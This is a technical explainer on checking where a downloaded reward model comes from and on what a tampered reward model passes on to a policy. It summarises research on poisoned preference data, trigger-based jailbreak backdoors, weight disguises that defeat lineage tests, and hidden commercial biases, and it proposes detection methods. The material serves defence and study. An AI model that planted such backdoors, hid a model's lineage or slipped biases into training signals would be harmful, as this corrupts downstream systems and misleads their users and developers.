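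Matching scores show, within the limits of the test inputs, that the team has assembled the model examplelab measured. The scores would also match if examplelab had made the same mistake as the team, for instance by training the adapter on the chat version of the base but computing the reference scores on the plain one. If the team has neither reference scores nor a credible statement of the base, it can only compare the weights statistically with those of candidate bases.

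## Testing which base model a checkpoint came from

Suppose examplelab also releases a full reward model, with all its weights in one checkpoint. The model card doesn't name a base, or names one that the team doubts. The team thinks the base may be `otherlab/base-8b` and has both sets of weights, so it can look for signs that one came from the other. These signs are hard to interpret because language models resemble each other for many reasons, including similar training data.

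### Descent and resemblance

A lineage test starts with the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. The tester measures how much they resemble each other and computes a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least that strong if the models were unrelated. A tiny p-value is good evidence against the null hypothesis. A large one doesn't show that the models are unrelated, because a descendant may have changed too much for the test to detect the relationship.

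A model descends from another if its training started from the other's weights, directly or through models in between. Descendants usually behave like their ancestors, but a model can behave like another without sharing any of its weights. Distillation is the hard case, because the developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the student started from random weights, it doesn't descend from the teacher, however well it imitates. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines independence this way, as do Thakur and Khoury.

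A student can also start from a third model's weights. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training existing base models on the outputs of its R1 model, so their weights come from those bases, but they learned some of their behaviour from R1. The team needs to know where the weights came from to find the base that an adapter fits. The teacher could matter too if the team is worried about opinions the reward model may have picked up.

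Similarity between two models can be a poor guide to whether they share a base model. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 fixed knowledge prompts and compared the tokens that their late layers favoured. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data and 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base.

### Comparing next tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' outputs, so it also works on a model behind an API. With examplelab's model as the suspect and otherlab's as the candidate parent, it has five steps:

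1. Collect short, incomplete sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Choose control models, which have similar abilities to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect.
3. Give every model the same prompts and record its most likely next token.
4. Compute the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate, and the share on which it agrees with each control.
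5. Report descent only if agreement with the candidate is significantly higher than with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The controls are necessary because no fixed percentage of agreement proves that a checkpoint came from a particular base model. Heavy fine-tuning can lower a checkpoint's agreement with its own base model, and two unrelated models for medical text may agree often.

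Suppose, with invented figures, that the team uses 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the candidate on 62% of them and with the closest control on 48%. If these percentages came from independent samples, the usual test statistic would be

$$z=\frac{0.62-0.48}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.62\times0.38}{1000}+\dfrac{0.48\times0.52}{1000}}}\approx 6.4$$

If the true agreement rates were equal, a value above 1.64 would occur 5% of the time, and a value above 6.4 less than once in a billion tests.

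However, the samples aren't independent, because both percentages come from the same 1,000 prompts. The formula allows for the possibility that the candidate happened to get an easier set of prompts than the control, which can't happen here. A paired test removes this source of uncertainty by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. The counts might look like this:

| | Control agrees with suspect | Control disagrees |
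|---|---|---|
| **Candidate agrees with suspect** | 400 | 220 |
| **Candidate disagrees** | 80 | 300 |

The 400 prompts on which both agree and the 300 on which neither does can't show which model is closer. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, therefore uses only the other 300:

$$z=\frac{220-80}{\sqrt{220+80}}\approx 8.1$$

Either test would detect a gap of 14 percentage points, but the choice matters when the gap is small. If the candidate agreed on 51% of prompts and the control on 48%, with 400 shared agreements as before, the independent formula would give about 1.3 and the paired test about 2.2. Only the paired result is significant at the 5% level. Nikolić and colleagues use shared prompts, but the z-test in their algorithm takes only the two percentages and the number of prompts, so it does not account for the pairing and probably misses some weak relationships.

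The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true ones (recall). These rates are approximate because the correct answers were uncertain for some models. Where a publisher hadn't stated a base model, they inferred it from names, descriptions or similar weights.

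On the larger of two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also detects real similarities between models that have no parent-child relationship. A paired test is more sensitive, so it might detect them too.

A z of 8.1 is therefore not proof of descent. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, two separate base models, agreed on 64% of prompts, more than the suspect and candidate in the example. A descendant of one could easily look like a descendant of the other if the tester left out the true parent. When the researchers picked only four controls at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other. So the team should include as many comparable base models as it can, especially otherlab's own.

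The published error rates assume that nobody is trying to defeat the test. A publisher who knew about it could add noise to the model's outputs. Changes made for legitimate reasons can also interfere. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes a different output-based test, warns that signals from particular responses may shift with prompting, deployment or further training.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of the examples in one training run instead of comparisons with other models. Developers shuffle their training examples, and later examples leave a stronger trace in the finished model. A developer who knows the order can check whether a suspect model's behaviour shows that pattern. Otherlab could run this test, but the team probably couldn't, because it doesn't have otherlab's training records.

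### Matching hidden units

With access to the weights, a tester can check for descent more directly. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change their order, so unit 17 in a descendant should still resemble unit 17 in its ancestor. In an independently trained model, the best match for unit 17 could be anywhere in the layer.

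To test whether a checkpoint came from a given base model, Zhu and colleagues pair the units of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order and combine the results across layers. If a layer had only four units, the pairing between two unrelated models would match the original order exactly one time in 24. A Llama 2 7B layer has 11,008 units, so a close match in order can't plausibly be an accident.

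They call this the constrained setting because it requires the same architecture and a training method that treats all hidden units alike. If either model meets the training condition, the p-value is exact under the null hypothesis, whatever data the developers used. The team could therefore rely on otherlab's training method to meet the condition, without having to trust examplelab's.

The researchers compared 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which gave 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was about $10^{-308}$, near the smallest number the computer could represent. One of the descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's own training. Reward-model training normally uses far less data than that, so the test should still be able to detect a reward model's base.

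A publisher can defeat the constrained test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The unconstrained setting allows for this and for changes in architecture. A Llama-style layer has two parallel sets of weights, the gate and up projections, whose outputs the model multiplies unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The tester therefore pairs units across the two models, once by gate activations and once by up activations, and checks whether the pairings agree.

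There is no proof that this second test gives a valid p-value, but its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs and was near zero for every related pair. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers of a Llama 2 descendant with newly trained ones. It also matched the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B to blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model. This fits Meta's account that it made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one.

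The team should set a much stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights and applied four weight tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, about what chance would produce. Since true relatives gave values hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, a threshold of $10^{-10}$ would miss few of them.

### Comparing residual signatures

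Thakur and Khoury compare what each block of a model contributes. A block adds a correction to the signal passing through it. In simplified form, one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, carries the signal into the block's hidden units, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, carries the result back. Their product is a square matrix:

$$M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Shuffling the hidden units by a permutation $P$ leaves this product unchanged, because $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}PW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. The tester therefore doesn't need to work out how someone might have reordered them.

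Training gives $M$ a component proportional to the identity matrix, even in unrelated models. A score based on that component alone did worse than guessing, so the method subtracts it. In a small example, the diagonal entries of $M$ average 2:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=M-2I=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The remainder $R$ is specific to the checkpoint. The method averages the cosine similarities between the remainders of corresponding blocks. A score near 1 indicates shared weights, while independently trained models score near 0. The threshold is the highest score the candidate gets with models known to be unrelated. Both checkpoints must have the same number of blocks and the same width.

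AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. It was 1.0 on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. Among the GPT-2-style models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after the researchers had removed 70% of its weights. Distilled students averaged 0.002, although distillation had made them behave more like their teachers.

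The new score and plain cosine similarity between the weights both achieved a perfect AUROC on the same pairs, so that result alone doesn't show that the new score is better. When the researchers shuffled hidden units, the AUROC for plain similarity fell to 0.86 on the small networks, while that of the new score stayed at 1.0.

Both groups also compared public models with Llama 2 7B. In the table, the output divergences and constrained-test p-values come from Zhu and colleagues, and the residual scores come from Thakur and Khoury. A lower divergence means more similar next-token probabilities.

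| Model | Descends from Llama 2 7B? | Output divergence (log) | p-value from weights | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | −10.87 | About $10^{-308}$ | 0.996 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | About $10^{-308}$ | 0.336 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes, through Code Llama | −10.24 | About $10^{-308}$ | – |
| Original LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 | – |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 | −0.00003 |
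| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |

The original LLaMA is closer to Llama 2 in its outputs than any of the three descendants are, although Meta trained the two separately. Both weight-based methods correctly classify every model they cover. The LLaMA result doesn't refute the next-token test, which uses a different measure of agreement and chooses prompts with no obvious continuation. But in that test, too, a model other than the true parent was closest to the suspect in 7% of cases on one benchmark and 11% on the other.

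The full residual-score comparison covered three descendants and seven unrelated models. The lowest score among the descendants, Code Llama's 0.336, is hundreds of times higher than the highest among the unrelated models, OpenLLaMA's 0.0004. The paper's text lists all seven unrelated models as below 0.00005, which contradicts its table, but the conclusion is the same. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this gap suggests, because with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the method can't establish a p-value below 1/8.

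### Disguised weights

A publisher who wants to hide a model's base can alter the weights without changing its outputs. Zhu and colleagues list six ways to do this, including shuffling units, rescaling matrices and rotating the signal that passes between blocks. They disguised Llama 2 and two of its descendants this way. The constrained tests then gave p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, as they might for unrelated models, but the unconstrained test still detected all three relationships.

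A low residual score can't clear a publisher who had a reason to hide the base, because the publisher could have rotated the model. Thakur and Khoury accept that rotation would destroy their score, but they argue that nobody can rotate a Llama-style model without changing its outputs, because the model has a separate learned scaling factor for each dimension of the signal. The 2025 paper shows how to get around this by absorbing the scaling factors into neighbouring matrices. It proves that the outputs stay the same, and its rotated copy of Llama 2 had no measurable output divergence from the original.

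A publisher willing to accept slightly worse outputs may also be able to disguise a checkpoint's base model. In an attack on small networks, performance fell by 1.5% when the residual score was lowered to the detection threshold, and by 12% when the score was pushed reliably below it. The constrained test is enough if the publisher simply forgot to fill in the model card, but the team should use the unconstrained test if it suspects deliberate concealment.

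### Reward models and adapters

The team can't run the next-token test on a reward model, because the score head has replaced the layer that produces token probabilities. The team could borrow that layer from otherlab's base, but this would bias the comparison towards otherlab. They can't compare scores either, because an ordinary base model doesn't produce any.

Weight tests are more promising because they compare the layers below the head. The team can leave out examplelab's score head and test the rest of the reward model. The published results are mainly for models that generate text, but extrapolating them to reward models seems safe because training a reward model is a form of fine-tuning. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with human feedback, had a residual score of 0.995 with its base model.

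An adapter file contains none of the base's weights, so a lineage test has nothing to compare. Merging the adapter into otherlab's base and testing the result would be circular, because the test would find the weights the team had just put there. In the GPT-2-style benchmark, models with a merged adapter scored at least 0.996 against their base, and an adapter merged into the wrong base could score just as high against that base.

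An adapter alone contains no base weights, so the team has to check how well it fits a candidate base model, for example by comparing its scores with the publisher's reference scores. The team can also ask examplelab for a merged checkpoint, which contains base weights.

### Two revisions of the same base

None of these tests has been shown to distinguish two revisions of one base model. The weight tests check for shared ancestry, and if otherlab made the second revision by training the first one further, examplelab's reward model shares ancestry with both. Zhu and colleagues leave telling a parent from a common ancestor to future work.

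*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a set of related models instead of a single parent. The set should contain all true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. This suits merged models and long chains of fine-tuning, but if the set contained both revisions, the team still wouldn't know which one to load.

The closest evidence comes from separate releases, which may differ much more than two revisions in one repository do. One of the next-token benchmarks included pairs of closely related bases, such as Qwen2 1.5B and Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, which have exactly the same number of parameters. Precision on that benchmark was 98% to 100% with 1,000 prompts, so the test can't have confused such pairs often.

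Wu and colleagues had more difficulty with the R1 distillations. Their method ranked the correct base among the top two candidates for all five, but put it first only once (an average rank of 1.8). Compression could also make a model's original harder to identify. A model compressed to 4 bits had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with its own original, only slightly above the 0.81 reached by the most similar pair of different models.

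A team with a merged checkpoint may be able to identify the revision without a statistical test. If examplelab used LoRA and also published the adapter, the team can subtract it from the merged weights $W$ to recover the base weights:

$$W_0=W-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The result should match the correct revision up to rounding error. Layers that the adapter doesn't change should match exactly if examplelab kept the same numerical precision. The test works only if the revisions have different weights and otherlab's repository still contains the right one. If otherlab changed only the tokenizer or chat template between revisions, you can't tell from the weights which revision examplelab used.

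## What a reward model passes on to the model trained against it

During training, the reward model's scores determine which of the policy's responses become more likely. The team then ships the policy without the reward model, but the policy can retain the effects of errors in those scores. How much carries over depends on the size of the errors, the strength of the penalty and what the policy writes during training.

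### The policy that perfect training would reach

The trainer pays the policy its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the policy's probability. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

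$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, state as

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's weight by $e$, about 2.7. (Christian and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, so a large $\beta$ in their notation means a weak penalty.)

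Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one of them harmful, and $\beta$ is 0.5. An unaltered reward model scores the harmful answer −2, and an altered one scores it +3.

| Answer | Reference probability | Honest reward | Optimal policy | Altered reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 1 | 92% | 1 | 50% |
| Vague | 0.39 | 0 | 8% | 0 | 4% |
| Harmful | 0.01 | −2 | 0.004% | 3 | 46% |

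With the unaltered scores, the harmful answer almost disappears. The altered score multiplies its weight by $e^6$, about 403, raising the answer from 1% under the reference model to nearly half of the total. The other two rewards are the same in both cases.

With the altered reward model, the harmful answer's share would be 9% at a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1 and 98% at 0.25. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still produce different policies. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels out in $Z(x)$.

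Real training falls short of this optimum, mainly because the policy learns only from its own responses. If it writes four responses to the prompt, the chance that any of them is the harmful one is about 4%, and rewarding the good answer makes the harmful one even rarer. The run also ends after a limited number of steps, and each update for one prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

A whole response usually has a probability far below 1%. For a harmful answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the altered reward model would have to give a score of about 7.6 to reach the same 46%. A publisher could arrange that, because a linear score head has no upper limit, unless the training code clips rewards. But the policy would almost never generate the answer, so it would rarely receive that score. The altered reward model is therefore most dangerous when it favours something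 the policy already does occasionally.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model that nobody has tampered with also pushes the policy towards preferences that nobody chose. For example, the two models trained on identical preference data ranked different words first, one "Love" and the other "Freedom". Christian and colleagues used exhaustive token search to measure how general such differences are. They gave a reward model a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, scored every token in its vocabulary as the response, and ranked the results. Because the search scores every token instead of a sample, the top-ranked token is the highest-scoring single-token answer.

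One study ran ten open reward models through 54 prompts, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. The Llama-based models leaned towards words about achievement and the Gemma-based ones towards words about relationships, but these leanings reversed on the negative prompts. This suggests that the models differ in what they favour, and not only in which words are common for them.

The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The difference is clearer among the top ten tokens, which matter most when a policy is optimized for high scores. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten were relationship words and none were achievement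 words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

Training can amplify small score differences. If a reward model scores "Freedom" 0.5 above "Love" and the reference model gives them equal probability, the optimal policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce "Freedom" as "Love" at a $\beta$ of 0.5, and 148 times as likely at 0.1. A team that trains a Llama policy against a Llama-based reward model may get the same tendency from both the reference probabilities and the reward, and the formula multiplies the two effects.

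To separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They trained one model from each base on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and the others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four snapshots, taken every 1,000 steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

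The final gap depended on the amount of data and very little on which dataset was used. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. Even that was not enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards relationship words more strongly than Gemma's. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its tendencies too.

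A model card that gives the number of preference pairs is therefore useful. If examplelab trained its adapter on 10,000 pairs, the team should expect many of otherlab's tendencies to remain in the scores.

The evidence is limited, most importantly because the study did not train a policy. The paper describes the bias as a difference in downstream behaviour, but it measured only the reward models' highest-scoring tokens. The formula makes an effect on the policy likely but does not show how large it would be. The answers were also single words, while a policy writes paragraphs, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The main comparison covers only two base families and two kinds of value.

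Far less data can shift a reward model when the data is harmful. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 training pairs were enough to make reward models favour harmful answers to open-ended general questions outside the training topics, while a benign control had no such effect. Language models trained on the same pairs shifted much less, though the comparison is rough because the shift was measured by likelihood in the language models and by comparing scores in the reward models. A publisher could cause this fault with one bad batch of labels, but a standard safety benchmark should reveal it because the fault appears without a trigger.

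### Experiments with poisoned preferences

An attacker would want a fault that such a benchmark does not reveal. *BadGPT* (April 2023) proposed a backdoored reward model that gives high scores to untruthful responses when a trigger is present. Two more demonstrations later that year used poisoning, which means deliberately putting wrong examples into training data.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the less harmful of two responses. In a chosen share of the conversations, they added a secret trigger and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA-2 and used PPO to train policies against them. The accuracies below are for the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

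| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, the reward model already got more triggered pairs wrong than right. The policies were harder to corrupt, and after one pass of PPO they had the backdoor only if at least 5% of the data was poisoned. A backdoored policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts on subjects that were not in its training data, but stayed safe without the trigger. Supervised training on the same poisoned data did not create such a general backdoor.

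A reward model that has already reversed its preference can still have little effect, because the effect also depends on the size of the score gap and on how many reinforcement learning prompts contain the trigger. Poisoning more data in this experiment increased both. It widened the gap in favour of harmful answers, which enters the formula exponentially, and it put the trigger into more of the reinforcement learning prompts because the researchers used the same prompts in both stages.

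With 3% of the data poisoned, two passes of PPO produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5% poisoned. Yet the policy in the 3% run encountered the trigger more often, about 2,550 times over two passes through some 1,280 triggered conversations, compared with about 2,130 times in the 5% run. The strength of the backdoor must therefore also depend on the size of the score gap or the variety of triggered prompts.

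In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had the less alarming goal of making the policy write longer answers and so cost more to run. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset without changing any text. They chose the labels either at random from pairs where flipping would favour the longer answer or by a selection method intended to keep the policy safe. Both versions affected every prompt, with no trigger.

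| | Clean | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Pairs in which the longer response scores higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Policy's average answer, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Policy's harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

With selected flips, the policy's answers became 36% longer on average, while the reward model's safety accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A separate attack used the same method to target exclamation marks, and their frequency in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The selection method assumes the attacker can see the entire preference dataset, as a publisher can but an ordinary annotator can't.

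### What later work adds

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, give reason to doubt Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that reinforcement learning might resist small poisoning attacks. Rando and Tramèr had called a 5% poisoning rate probably impractical. Dutta, Xu and colleagues used a broad class of naturally worded messages as the trigger instead of one fixed word. They mostly studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they repeated the attack with PPO. Poisoning 1% of the data made a three-billion-parameter Llama model give harmful answers to 65.5% of triggered prompts, including triggers with wording it had never seen, compared with 22.1% of normal inputs.

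The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Dutta and colleagues targeted one kind of harmful request, and Rando and Tramèr had also found that an attack confined to one topic needs less poisoned data. The studies also used different models and measures of harm. PPO was somewhat more resistant than DPO in the newer study, but a team can't assume that less than 5% poisoned data is safe. Backdoors can also be planted without a reward model. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with about 2% poisoned data in training where fixed rules check the answers.

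*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) concerns computer games, but it is closer to the case of a downloaded file. A developer who trains a game-playing agent often downloads another agent as its opponent. The paper presents a malicious opponent that made only legal moves and had no access to the weights or rewards of the agent trained against it. By choosing when to lose, it taught that agent a bad habit that any later opponent could trigger.

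When the trigger appeared at a rate of 3% during training, it later worked 31% to 91% of the time, depending on the game and the victim's design. In the worst case, the victim's average result fell by more than 80%. Further training against normal opponents reduced one trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

A reward model doesn't play against the policy, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the mechanism is the same because an outsider's component supplies the signal the victim learns from, while the victim's own code and data remain unchanged. The malicious opponent also needed program logic to track its results and switch between behaviours, which a careful user might find by reading the code. A reward model needs no such logic, since Rando and Tramèr's reward model held the whole backdoor in ordinary weights.

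### From poisoned data to a malicious checkpoint

Most of these attackers corrupt a small part of somebody else's data. A malicious examplelab would be in a stronger position, because it trains the reward model itself. With no colleague or quality check to stop it, it could mislabel as many triggered pairs as it liked, widen the score gap, and check before release that ordinary accuracy looked normal.

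But examplelab doesn't choose the team's prompts. Suppose the team trains on 20,000 of them and the trigger is an invented word. The word probably never appears, so the policy never receives a corrupted score and has no occasion to learn the backdoor. If the trigger is a subject that comes up in 2% of prompts, the policy meets it 400 times per pass. That is well below the 2,130 triggered conversations in the successful experiment, though a wider score gap might make up for some of the difference. Examplelab also has no control over the penalty weight, the length of the run or the starting policy. (The starting policy may not be much of an obstacle, as Rando and Tramèr note that their attack also works when the supervised fine-tuning data is clean.)

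*BadGPT* is closest to this case in design because its attacker releases the reward model for others to use. But the attacker also supplies the reinforcement learning algorithm and puts the trigger into the prompts. A team that loads examplelab's adapter into its own trainer gives a potential attacker much less control.

*RLHFPoison* tests how loading a bad reward model affects the policy trained against it. Wang and colleagues trained the clean and poisoned policies from the same starting point, on the same prompts and with the same algorithm, so only the reward model differed. They also ran a backdoor version in which the trigger was a common way of wording a question. The dataset already contained questions worded that way, so they didn't have to alter any prompts.

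The backdoor reached the policy, but it also affected answers to questions without the trigger. Answers were 24% longer than the baseline's on triggered questions and 14% longer on all others. The share of harmful answers to those other questions also rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. An attentive team might have noticed either the longer answers or the increase in harmful ones. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and drew on the same collection of prompts, so a stranger's reward model might transfer its preferences less well.

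It is reasonable to infer that a policy will pick up a reward model's preference if that preference applies to all prompts, or to a common kind of prompt. The inference is weak for a backdoor triggered by a secret word, because the word has to happen to appear in the team's data. A malicious publisher therefore has more to gain from a modest, constant bias, such as extra points for mentioning one company's products. The bias needs no trigger, and the policy will write a few answers that mention those products on its own, which the reward model will then favor.

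The malicious repositories found on Hugging Face in 2026, which carried malware or altered templates, are weak evidence of how often a reward model passes a hidden preference to the model trained against it. Such a reward model wouldn't steal anything or contact a server, and a team that noticed the preference in its trained model might blame its own training.

### Why average accuracy can miss a backdoor

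A benchmark averages over its test pairs. If a share $q$ of them contains the trigger, the reported accuracy is

$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

With 5% of its training data poisoned, Rando and Tramèr's reward model had an accuracy of 74.4% on test pairs without the trigger, slightly better than the unpoisoned model's 73.1%, and 28.2% on pairs with it. If 1% of the test pairs contained the trigger, the poisoned model's overall accuracy would be 73.9%. The test set had about 2,200 pairs, so chance alone makes the result vary by about 0.9 points either way. The trigger would have to appear in about 4% of the pairs to lower the result by twice that much.

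Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gap, and it covers only the responses in the test. In the example with three answers, the altered reward model still ranks the good answer above the vague one, so it gets perfect accuracy on a benchmark that contains only such pairs. The policy isn't limited to those pairs, and over thousands of updates it can find the response that the benchmark left out.

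Random label flips in *RLHFPoison* show that the problem can occur without a backdoor. The clean and randomly poisoned reward models had almost identical safety accuracies (69.92% and 69.86%), yet the policy trained against the poisoned one gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. Wang and colleagues question whether a more accurate reward model reliably produces a safer policy.

A specific test for length preference would have done better. The share of pairs in which the longer response scores higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2% after selected flips, and a team could have noticed this if it had a reason to check length and a trustworthy figure to compare with.

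### Looking for a hidden preference

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a safe file format does not help here, and scanners for malicious code do not help either.

Many defences against backdoors search the training data for suspicious examples, but the team has only the finished weights. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of examples with the highest training loss, the policy still wrote longer answers than the clean one for 65% of prompts, down from 73%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences, some of which filter data while others change the trained model or monitor its output. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of prompts with new triggers. Five defences left the success rate above 70%, and the sixth, which merges the model's weights with another model's, reduced it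 to 53.2%. These tests were on a small policy trained with DPO, so they are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on a reward model.

Tests based on scores are more promising if the team can guess the trigger. For five poisoned policies, Xie and colleagues compared how much training had raised the probability of a harmful answer and of a harmless one. Without a trigger, the harmful answer's probability had risen more on about 20% of prompts. This share rose to about 40% with other models' triggers and to nearly 99% with the correct one. The researchers had used the correct trigger to produce the harmful answers, so the experiment shows how well the method confirms a known trigger, not how well it would find an unknown one.

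The team can run a simpler version on a reward model, which gives its scores directly. The team takes 100 pairs of responses in which one is obviously better, adds a candidate phrase to each prompt and counts how often the order reverses. Testing a thousand phrases would require 200,000 scores, and most teams that can train a policy have enough compute for that. A drop from 74% to 28% is about ten times the random variation for 100 pairs, so it would stand out even among a thousand tests. The method misses phrases that aren't on the list and triggers that depend on two conditions at once.

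Exhaustive token search finds the one-word answers that a reward model scores highest, without needing a list of suspected biases. Asking for the best bank or the best phone could therefore expose a crude commercial bias. The search would miss a preference that appears only in long answers.

The best place to look for a trigger is the team's own training prompts. A trigger that never occurs there has almost no way of affecting the policy, however strongly the reward model reacts to it, so the team has a finite set of prompts to search. Before training, it can generate several responses to every prompt, score them, and read the highest-scoring ones. It should repeat this during training, since the policy will by then write responses that it didn't write at the start.

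### A second, independent reward model

Reading thousands of responses is slow, but a second reward model can help select which ones to read by showing where the two models disagree. Unaltered models also disagree often, so a disagreement alone is weak evidence of tampering. If two unaltered models each rank 74% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on only about 62% of pairs. An altered model that ranks 28% of triggered pairs correctly would agree with an unaltered one on about 39% of them.

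Suppose the trigger occurs in 400 of the team's 20,000 prompts. With one pair of responses per prompt, the overall agreement falls by less than half a percentage point, so a team that looks only at the average would miss the problem, as the benchmark did. If the team groups the prompts by subject or wording and the 400 land in one group, the fall from 62% to 39% in that group is easy to see.

The second model must also measure the quality that the first one distorts. Rando and Tramèr scored their policies' answers with a clean reward model, which clearly revealed the backdoor because it had learned to score harmlessness and the backdoor produced harm. Wang and colleagues' clean reward model would not have revealed that the long-winded policy's answers had grown by a third, since it gave that policy an average score of 2.69, higher than the 2.54 it gave the clean policy.

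Reward models published by different accounts may not be independent. Two models built on Llama may share its tendencies, as Christian and colleagues' results suggest, and two honest publishers who trained on the same poisoned public dataset may have released the same backdoor. The team should choose a second model with a different base and different preference data. Lineage tests can help check whether the bases differ, but the team has to rely on the publishers' disclosures about the data.

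The team can also train against both models at once. In the example with three answers, let the second model be honest and give the harmful answer −2. The optimal policy then depends on how the trainer combines the scores:

| Training signal | Harmful answer's share if the altered score is +3 | If it is +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model alone | 46% | Almost 100% |
| Average of the two | 0.6% | 86% |
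| Lower of the two | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Averaging the scores of two reward models protects against a moderate alteration to one of them, but an extreme score dominates the average. Taking the lower score works in both cases. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the team first has to put both models' scores on a common scale, for instance by measuring each model's mean and spread on the same set of ordinary responses.

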